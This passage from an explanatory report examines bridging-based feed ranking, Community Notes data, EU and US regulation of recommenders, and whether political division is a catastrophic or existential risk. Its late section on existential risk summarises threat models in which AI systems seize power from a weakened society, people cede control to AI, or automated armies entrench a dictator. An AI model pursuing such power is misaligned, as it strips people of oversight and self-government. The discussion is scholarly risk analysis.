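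0.40 × (1 + 8.97 / k)

The bar is 0.44 with 100 ratings and 0.76 with 10. In the example, the pull would lower note A's intercept from 0.60 to about 0.55, which is still enough. With ten ratings of the same quality, note A would fail.

Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every other check in a reconstruction of X's main algorithm. A third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Waiting rarely helps, because 69% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established contributors after three days.

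### Speed, coverage and effect

Between November 2025 and August 2026, X published 91,670 of 857,256 new notes, or 10.7%. Meta has reported a rate of about 6%. Studies of X found that notes appear an average of 26 hours after the original post, and by then roughly 80% of the post's engagement has usually happened. Laprevotte cites research in which published notes reduced resharing by 45 to 62%. If a note halves the remaining fifth of a post's spread, it prevents about a tenth of the total.

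The delay matters most in an emergency. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), an opinion from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, cites an analysis of five prominent accounts that spread false claims during the 2024 riots in Southport, England. The accounts published 1,060 posts at the height of the riots, and only one of those posts received a note.

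AI can write more notes, but users still have to rate them before X publishes them. Li and Bakker ran an AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all marked the AI's notes as helpful more often, although the advantage was smallest on the right. But X published 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human notes. X let AI writers work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings.

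Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes that X has already published. In a replay of past data, adding this rule to X's own system would have published 39% more notes. Randomly chosen raters found the added notes about as helpful as those that only X's system published (86% in both cases), but less helpful than X's published notes overall (91%). The rule would make it harder for a few accounts to block a note but easier for them to promote one.

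The switch to bridging may also have changed how raters behaved. Bertani and colleagues compared 4,367 contributors before and after the switch. An index of how sharply they split into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65, while the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. People disagreed more, but less along party lines. The programme was growing at the time, so the new rule may not be the cause, though the results were similar for contributors who were active in both periods. Independent judges rated the later notes higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

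This evidence shows that a platform can run bridging on a large scale, and that the method is slow when it has to wait for votes. It is weak evidence about affective polarisation, because the studies measured raters and resharing rather than readers' feelings about the other party. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested this more directly, and its bridging ranker had a small effect on those feelings that was not statistically significant.

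### Would people leave?

Companies have some reason to fear that a calmer feed would cost them money, because both the experiment that hid toxic posts and Facebook's attempt to suppress objectionable ones led people to use the platform less.

The effect on engagement seems to depend on the ranker's design. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranker that penalised toxicity increased the time users spent on X, while the one that favoured posts with approval from both parties reduced it. A company could also apply a new objective only to political posts, which are a small part of most feeds, and keep ranking everything else by engagement.

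Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes an experiment in which William Brady and colleagues randomly gave 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 American election. One ranked posts by engagement, another was chronological, and the third reduced the reach of accounts that engagement ranking tends to favour too much, so that the feed better reflected what people on the network were posting.

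After the election, the engagement feed showed 57% more political posts than the chronological one. Its users also overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other side. The representative feed contained fewer toxic posts than the engagement feed, and its users said they enjoyed the platform more. That is encouraging, but a company would still want to know whether they came back as often and saw as many advertisements.

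### Justified anger and unpopular minorities

A penalty for hostility can push down posts by people with good reason to be angry. The classifiers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge lowered posts for "moral outrage" as well as for insults and attacks on a person's identity. In Myanmar, a furious post about burned Rohingya villages might have scored badly on such a measure, while the army chief's calm statement that the country had "no Rohingya race" might have passed. Kreiss and McGregor's warning about movements for equality applies here, because such movements often need to make other people uncomfortable.

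Designers can respond by targeting a narrower category of posts. Piccardi and colleagues defined hostility strictly enough that anger at a government's actions would not count by itself. This protects more legitimate protest, but it still relies on a language model to distinguish protest from hostility in every dialect and political dispute.

A different weakness of bridging is that two large groups that disagree about nearly everything may share a prejudice against a third. The Oversight Board warns that this prejudice could then serve as the "bridge". Suppose two rival camps have 45 raters each and a minority has 10. The minority's raters have a viewpoint of 0 because the camps' main quarrel doesn't concern them. If 90% of each camp and nobody in the minority approves of a false note about the minority, the note has the approval of 81% of all raters. With the baseline from the earlier example,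 its intercept is 0.81 − 0.2 = 0.61, slightly higher than note A's. Requiring support from both ends of the viewpoint scale wouldn't block the note, because both camps approve of it.

The scale may also measure the wrong division. An expert told the Board that if contributors in some country mostly disagreed about a football star, the algorithm would learn to bridge that disagreement. Experts also told the Board that a system could technically use several scales. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X has kept to one "to avoid overfitting" (mistaking chance patterns for real ones) and expects to add more as its data grow. Selvam and colleagues caution that extra scales might pick up differences in humour or writing style instead of politics. Bridging is least proven in the places where division is most dangerous. The Board recommends extreme caution in countries where a single scale can't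 describe the divisions behind political violence, and advises Meta not to introduce notes during crises or long conflicts.

### Who decides what counts as hostile

When a feed penalises certain content, the company or its contractor defines what counts. Brady says that his team's feed avoids "any kind of top-down decision about content itself", since it only evens out how much reach different users get. But somebody still has to decide which accounts get too much. With bridging, raters judge each note, but the company decides who may rate and sets the threshold.

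Engagement ranking involves the same sort of decision. When Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, it made a choice about public debate without describing it as one. Since no ranking is neutral, it is more useful to demand that outsiders can check a ranking than to demand neutrality. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code, which let researchers find the flaws described above. Selvam and colleagues also showed that coordinated accounts could fake agreement between camps, and X responded by checking scores against ratings it had requested from contributors. Meta had not released comparable data when the Oversight Board wrote its opinion, so the Board could not say how well Meta's version works.

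### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, including harm to civic discourse, elections and public security, though it doesn't name polarisation. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find and lists changes to recommender systems as one way to do so, but the law doesn't specify what a feed should maximise. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

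Article 38 also requires at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict users' interests. That version can still rank by engagement. When the rule took effect in 2023, TikTok offered a feed of videos popular locally and around the world, which rewards whatever attracts the most attention overall. The option also does little if it is hard to keep switched on. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the one without profiling.

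In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks and other transparency breaches (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). It was already investigating recommenders, having opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and TikTok in February 2024, but its findings about TikTok's feed came only in 2026. In January 2026 it extended its investigation of X to whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks from its recommender, including its planned switch to one built on Grok, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

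In February the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its personalised recommender, broke the law. Matheson's *EU Commission finds platforms addictive design breaches DSA* notes that the Commission suggested TikTok would have to adapt the recommender to comply. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reports a similar finding against Meta in July.

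The November case comes closest to addressing the engagement objective. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns the "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed treats repeated watching as a sign of interest and recommends more of the same. The Commission's examples were videos about sadness and body image, but the same reasoning could apply to politically hostile videos. TikTok disputes the finding.

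Preliminary findings don't require a company to change anything, and by late 2026 the Commission had not ordered any platform to rank by something other than predicted engagement. The DSA has given users a way to avoid profiling, but platforms still rank their default feeds largely by engagement.

### American proposals and free speech

The First Amendment limits how American lawmakers can regulate ranking. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles and orders other people's posts according to its own standards. A law that required companies to rank hostile posts lower would regulate speech by its content, and courts rarely uphold such laws. The Court left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. A pure engagement ranker might therefore have a weaker claim to protection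 than one designed to promote civility.

Proposals in Congress mostly avoid prescribing what feeds should optimise for. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, first introduced in the Senate in 2019, would make large platforms offer a feed that doesn't use personal data unless the user has expressly provided it for that purpose. The Algorithm Accountability Act, introduced in November 2025, would narrow Section 230, the law that shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, so that people could sue when a recommender foreseeably contributes to bodily injury or death. The bill would not cover a slow rise in partisan dislike.

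Courts may narrow Section 230's protection without Congress. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit over the death of a ten-year-old after TikTok recommended a video of a choking "challenge". The judges reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't cover. If other courts agree, the argument that ranking is a company's own speech, which protects the company from rules about ranking, could also expose it to lawsuits over what it recommends.

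States have regulated feeds most strictly for children. California and New York passed laws in 2024 that bar personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block California's rule on feeds. Such laws can take a child off engagement-based ranking, but they don't cover adults' feeds or require platforms to rank for bridging or any other new objective.

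## Whether a divided society is a catastrophic risk

How far governments should go in regulating feeds depends partly on how bad a divided society could get. People who agree about what feeds do may still disagree about how bad the division could get. They use "catastrophe" for very different amounts of harm. Some think societies usually recover from deep division, while others fear that AI could make the damage permanent.

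### Three thresholds

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked AI experts to rate possible harms on a five-level scale. The fourth level, "severe", covers events that kill up to a million people and authoritarian takeovers. That is a reasonable definition of "serious harm". The fifth level, "catastrophic", requires more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy.

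Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set a higher threshold for a global catastrophe in their book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They did not define it exactly, but thought that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not qualify and that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage would.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so the harm must be permanent. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) adopts this definition. Human extinction is the standard example, but Ord also includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship.

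| Threshold | Deaths | What else would count |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm ("severe" in the survey) | Up to 1 million | An authoritarian takeover |
| Global catastrophe, in the survey | More than 1 million | $100 billion in losses, or global democratic collapse |
| Global catastrophe, Bostrom and Ćirković | 10,000 is too few, 10 million is enough | $10 trillion in losses |
| Existential catastrophe, Ord | Everyone, or any number if recovery is impossible | A permanent, dystopian dictatorship |

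The killings in Myanmar, with perhaps 10,000 deaths, were a serious harm but do not meet either definition of a global catastrophe. Some civil wars have killed far more people. By common estimates, at least 20 million died in the Taiping civil war in nineteenth-century China. Division therefore contributed to global catastrophes long before engagement-driven ranking existed. China recovered, so this war was not an existential catastrophe.

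### Division that ends self-government

Division could itself be a catastrophe if it ended self-government for good. The argument starts from McCoy's tipping point, where each camp fears the other so much that it lets its own leaders break the rules. One of those leaders then takes control of the courts, the army and the elections, and makes sure nobody can ever remove him.

Dictators have found this last step difficult because they depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the East German security forces did not shoot. The government fell within weeks. Bales suggests that autonomous militaries and surveillance technology might give autocrats unprecedented power. An automated army would fire on a crowd if ordered to, and software that scans everyone's messages could find the organisers before anyone marched.

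Most democratic breakdowns fall far short of an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts a loss of human influence as existential only if it is permanent and cannot realistically be reversed. Turkey does not meet this condition. Its opposition won local elections in Istanbul and Ankara in 2024, more than ten years after experts stopped classing the country as a democracy.

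A dictatorship in one country would also leave most of humanity outside its rule. It would be much more dangerous in a country that led the world in AI, because the dictator might be able to dominate other countries too.

Even then, division would explain only how the ruler came to power. The technology would make that rule permanent, and a popular leader or a group of generals could use it in a country with little partisan hatred. Limits on automated weapons and surveillance would therefore address the existential part of this scenario more directly than a less divisive feed would.

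### Division as a risk factor

Ord also uses the term "existential risk factor" for a condition that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, or weakens our ability to respond to one, without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which probably wouldn't end humanity's future but could lead governments to use nuclear weapons or develop something worse.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) apply the idea of an existential risk factor to AI that already exists or is close to being built. They propose that some of its documented effects raise existential risk even if nobody ever builds AI with human-level general abilities. They focus on how AI affects the security of information and the balance of power between states, companies and the public. They list extreme polarisation among the harms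 that large technology companies cause their users.

Division could act as a risk factor by hindering cooperation. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of AI risks, includes an assessment that wider use of content selection algorithms could reduce trust in credible sources shared across parties. That would make it harder to address threats such as pandemics and climate change. Division could also make international agreements harder to reach. An American treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote, so a party that refuses to give the president a success can usually block an agreement on dangerous weapons or AI.

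A simple formula gives the size of a risk factor:

added risk = P × r

Here P is the chance of an existential catastrophe without severe division, and r is the proportion by which severe division raises it. If P is 5% over the next century and r is 10%, severe division raises the chance to 5.5%, an added risk of half a percentage point, or 1 in 200.

To find the part that engagement ranking is responsible for, we multiply again by its share of the division. The table uses a tenth, which is a guess, but it is in the same range as the result of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where new rankers undid about 6% of the growth in the American party gap since 1978.

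| Division raises the chance of catastrophe by | Added risk | Part due to ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 percentage points | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | 0.5 percentage points | 1 in 2,000 |
| 50% | 2.5 percentage points | 1 in 400 |

Even the middle row's 1 in 2,000 chance of losing all 8 billion people alive is an expected loss of 4 million lives, before counting future generations. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat Bostrom's argument that reducing a risk can be extremely valuable even if the risk is improbable.

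But this reasoning turns almost any guess into an enormous number, and nobody has measured r. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their claim a hypothesis and do not estimate AI's net effect, which also includes its help in preventing catastrophes. For some dangers, r might even be negative. For example, a bitterly divided country may be too disorganised to win an arms race, or may have enough opponents of a reckless project to stop it.

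The category of risk factors is also very wide, since it probably includes corruption, bad schools and long recessions, which all make it harder to handle an emergency. Comparing division with other risk factors is more useful. Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6 and guessed that roughly a tenth of it would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. By those estimates, the possibility of great-power war adds about 1.7 percentage points of risk, more than three times the figure in the middle row of the table.

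Division within countries could come closer to that figure if it made such wars more likely. Political scientists have long suspected that leaders in trouble at home start conflicts abroad to rally support, but the evidence is mixed.

### Harms that accumulate

Ord thinks of a catastrophe as a "single decisive event". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also worked on the user-tampering simulation, thinks this leaves out an important possibility. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she contrasts this "decisive" view with an "accumulative" one. On the accumulative view, many smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, none of which does much damage on its own.

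Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience. Five problems, one of them political division, take away 15 points each, which leaves 25. A shock that takes away 35 points then destroys the society. If any one of the five problems had been absent, the society would have had 40 points and survived.

Because all five problems were necessary for the collapse, it is hard to say how much of the blame belongs to division. Solving any one of them would have prevented it, so the best one to work on might be the one that takes the fewest resources to solve. But if ranking caused a tenth of the division, replacing it would restore only 1.5 points, and the society would still collapse.

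Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, breaks a similar argument into three claims.

1. AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and the concentration of wealth.
2. These harms will interact, so that the total is much worse than the sum of the parts.
3. The total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Bales calls this a polycrisis. He supports the second claim mostly by arguing that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Inequality can cause unrest, repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, and rich people who are insulated from the damage have less reason to act. Disinformation can leave people in separate bubbles, unable to agree on what the problems are. This last mechanism is closest to the worry about feeds, although Bales is mainly concerned with false content written by AI. He also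 notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far.

From there he sees three routes to an existential catastrophe. Power could become concentrated in very few hands, people could hand over so many decisions to AI that nobody controls the result, or AI systems could seize power from a society too weak to stop them. He describes all three as speculative. He wants to show that the scenario is plausible enough to study, so he deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong.

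This approach leaves out much of what protects societies, because harms can also provoke a response. Bales mentions that dramatic AI accidents might encourage careful regulation. Facebook responded to harm when it cut the weight of reshares, though its later retreat from a stronger change shows that such corrections can be weak.

The accumulative view is also hard to test. Kasirzadeh leaves locating the critical threshold to other work. As with the earlier model of a threshold for hostility, researchers who measured only modest harm still would not know how close a society was to collapse.

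Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that doesn't need a shock in *Gradual Disempowerment*. States have some reason to serve their citizens because they depend on them for taxes, work and military service. Culture tends to suit people because people create it and pass it on. If AI did most of the work, governments could ignore citizens more easily. If AI also produced much of what people read and watch, ideas that are bad for people might spread.

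Division could speed up this loss of influence by preventing people from agreeing on limits. But the same loss could happen in a friendly, united society, perhaps with fewer objections. Reducing hostility between parties would not remove the main cause.

### What 272 experts believe

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to put numbers on such risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks that they knew about, experts divided 100 points among the five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that existing practices continue, and once assuming that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to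 reduce the risk.

The risk closest to division is "pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality". With the additional efforts, the experts put its chance of catastrophic harm at between 5% and 10%. They expected those efforts to make the outcomes of every risk milder, so their figure without them was probably higher. Without them, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Loss of consensus reality was not among the five risks with the worst expected harm, whose chances of catastrophe ranged from 12.8% to 21.5%. But 21.6% of all the experts named it among their three greatest concerns, the same share as for AI with dangerous capabilities.

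Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the rubric could move a risk above or below 10%. The rubric has ten columns for different types of harm. Experts who expected several types were told to use the highest level among them, according to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*.

This makes the threshold easier to reach than readers might expect from the word "catastrophic". A loss of $100 billion is enough, although it is less than a thousandth of annual world output. The top level in the column on harmful content includes civil wars. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

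The experts also seem to have disagreed about which harms to count. One argued that a lack of shared reality was already catastrophic, citing the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths from Covid-19. These all involve disagreement, but AI caused at most a small part of them.

A bigger problem for the argument about engagement ranking is that the survey defines the risk as highly personalised, AI-generated misinformation that traps people in filter bubbles. A feed full of real posts by infuriating opponents would hardly fit that definition, so the survey is little help in judging how likely engagement ranking is to cause a catastrophe.

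The experts may also be too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. But much of the gap between these and the experts' estimates comes from the threshold for a catastrophe, which one tournament set at about 800 million deaths.

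### The case for calling it recoverable

Sceptics can accept that division does grave harm and still reject the word "catastrophic", because societies have recovered from worse. Around 700,000 people died in the American Civil War, but the United States remained one country and continued to hold elections. Spain had a civil war in the 1930s and then a dictatorship until Franco's death in 1975, but held free elections two years later. McCoy, Press and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Pernicious Polarization*, counted more than 100 cases since 1900 in which a country's polarisation fell from a pernicious level and stayed below it for at least five years.

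These recoveries were often slow and painful. Spaniards waited almost four decades, and in the cases McCoy and colleagues studied, most declines in polarisation followed an upheaval such as a war, a foreign intervention or regime change. That a society is recoverable is little comfort to the people who die or spend their lives under a dictator before it recovers.

Past recoveries also can't rule out a small chance of permanent catastrophe. McCoy and Press counted 52 episodes of pernicious polarisation in democracies, none of which led to an existential catastrophe. If the episodes were independent and future ones were similar, this record would still be compatible with a chance of up to about 5.6% per episode, since at that rate 52 episodes would pass without a catastrophe about 5% of the time (0.944⁵² ≈ 0.05). The true chance is probably far lower. But we could not have observed a past human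 extinction, and few of those societies had nuclear weapons or advanced AI.

The sceptics also argue that if 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, calling a risk catastrophic does little to help anyone choose between them. A foundation that wants to prevent extinction might move money from pandemic defences to social media research because both are now listed as catastrophic risks. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step towards an existential catastrophe is not evidence for the whole path, and that it is much easier to show severe disruption than to show that humanity could not recover.

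Kasirzadeh objects to separating the two kinds of risk so sharply. She gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who distinguished his worries about extinction from Timnit Gebru's concerns about AI ethics, which he did not consider existentially serious. She argues that if social harms weaken a society's defences, people who want to prevent extinction should care about those harms too.

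Work on feed ranking may also take few resources from work on catastrophic risks. Engineers who change the weights in a feed would rarely have worked on vaccines otherwise, and a platform can test a new ranker without taking money from pandemic preparedness. A harm that affects billions of people is worth reducing even if it does not threaten human survival.

Telling people that society is close to collapse could also make each camp even more afraid of the other.

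### Four tests

The four positions seem to differ considerably on how severe the harm would be, how far it would reach, whether it would last, and how much of it ranking would cause.

| Position | Severity | Reach | Permanence | Share due to ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division ends self-government | Very high | One country, unless it can dominate others | Depends on surveillance and automated weapons | Unknown, and only for the ruler's rise to power |
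| Division is a risk factor | That of the catastrophe it makes more likely | Worldwide | That of the catastrophe | A fraction of an increase nobody has measured |
| Division is one of many harms that accumulate | Up to the collapse of civilisation | Worldwide | Assumed, with no known threshold | Hard to separate from other causes |
| Division is grave but recoverable | Up to mass killing | Usually a country or region | Often years or decades | Probably small on average, perhaps larger in some cases |

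History best supports the last position, because many societies have divided severely and recovered. Division could still be a risk factor, since a country may recover from it and yet have been unable to cooperate when a pandemic or an AI system required it. The partisan response to Covid-19 makes this plausible, but there is no comparable evidence that a worse epidemic would lead to an existential catastrophe.

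The weakest part of every version of the argument is the claim that ranking contributes much to division. None of the evidence so far shows that its contribution is large, although its effects on authors and politicians are hard to measure. Someone worried mainly about existential risk would probably find more direct ways to reduce it than changing how feeds rank posts.

### When agreement is the danger

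A society can also suffer from too little open disagreement. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported huge harvests because it was dangerous to contradict the party's claims. The state took grain on the basis of these reports, and by most estimates between 15 and 45 million people died in the famine that followed. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that democracies with a free press avoid famines on this scale because journalists and opposition parties make it politically damaging for a government to ignore hunger.

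This enforced agreement killed enough people to count as a global catastrophe on either definition. It could also be harder to reverse than division, because a government that suppresses all opposition removes the people who could organise against it and might correct its mistakes.

Ranking insults lower in a feed is very far from running a police state, but a classifier that finds hostile posts about a party could also find posts that criticise a government, and a ruler could make a platform use it that way. The danger grows if a few companies' chatbots also give most people the same account of events.

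Any assessment of a programme against division should therefore include this risk. Suppose the programme removed the half a percentage point of added risk in the earlier example, but gave the government enough control over public debate to raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 1% to 2%. The total risk would be about half a percentage point higher than without the programme.
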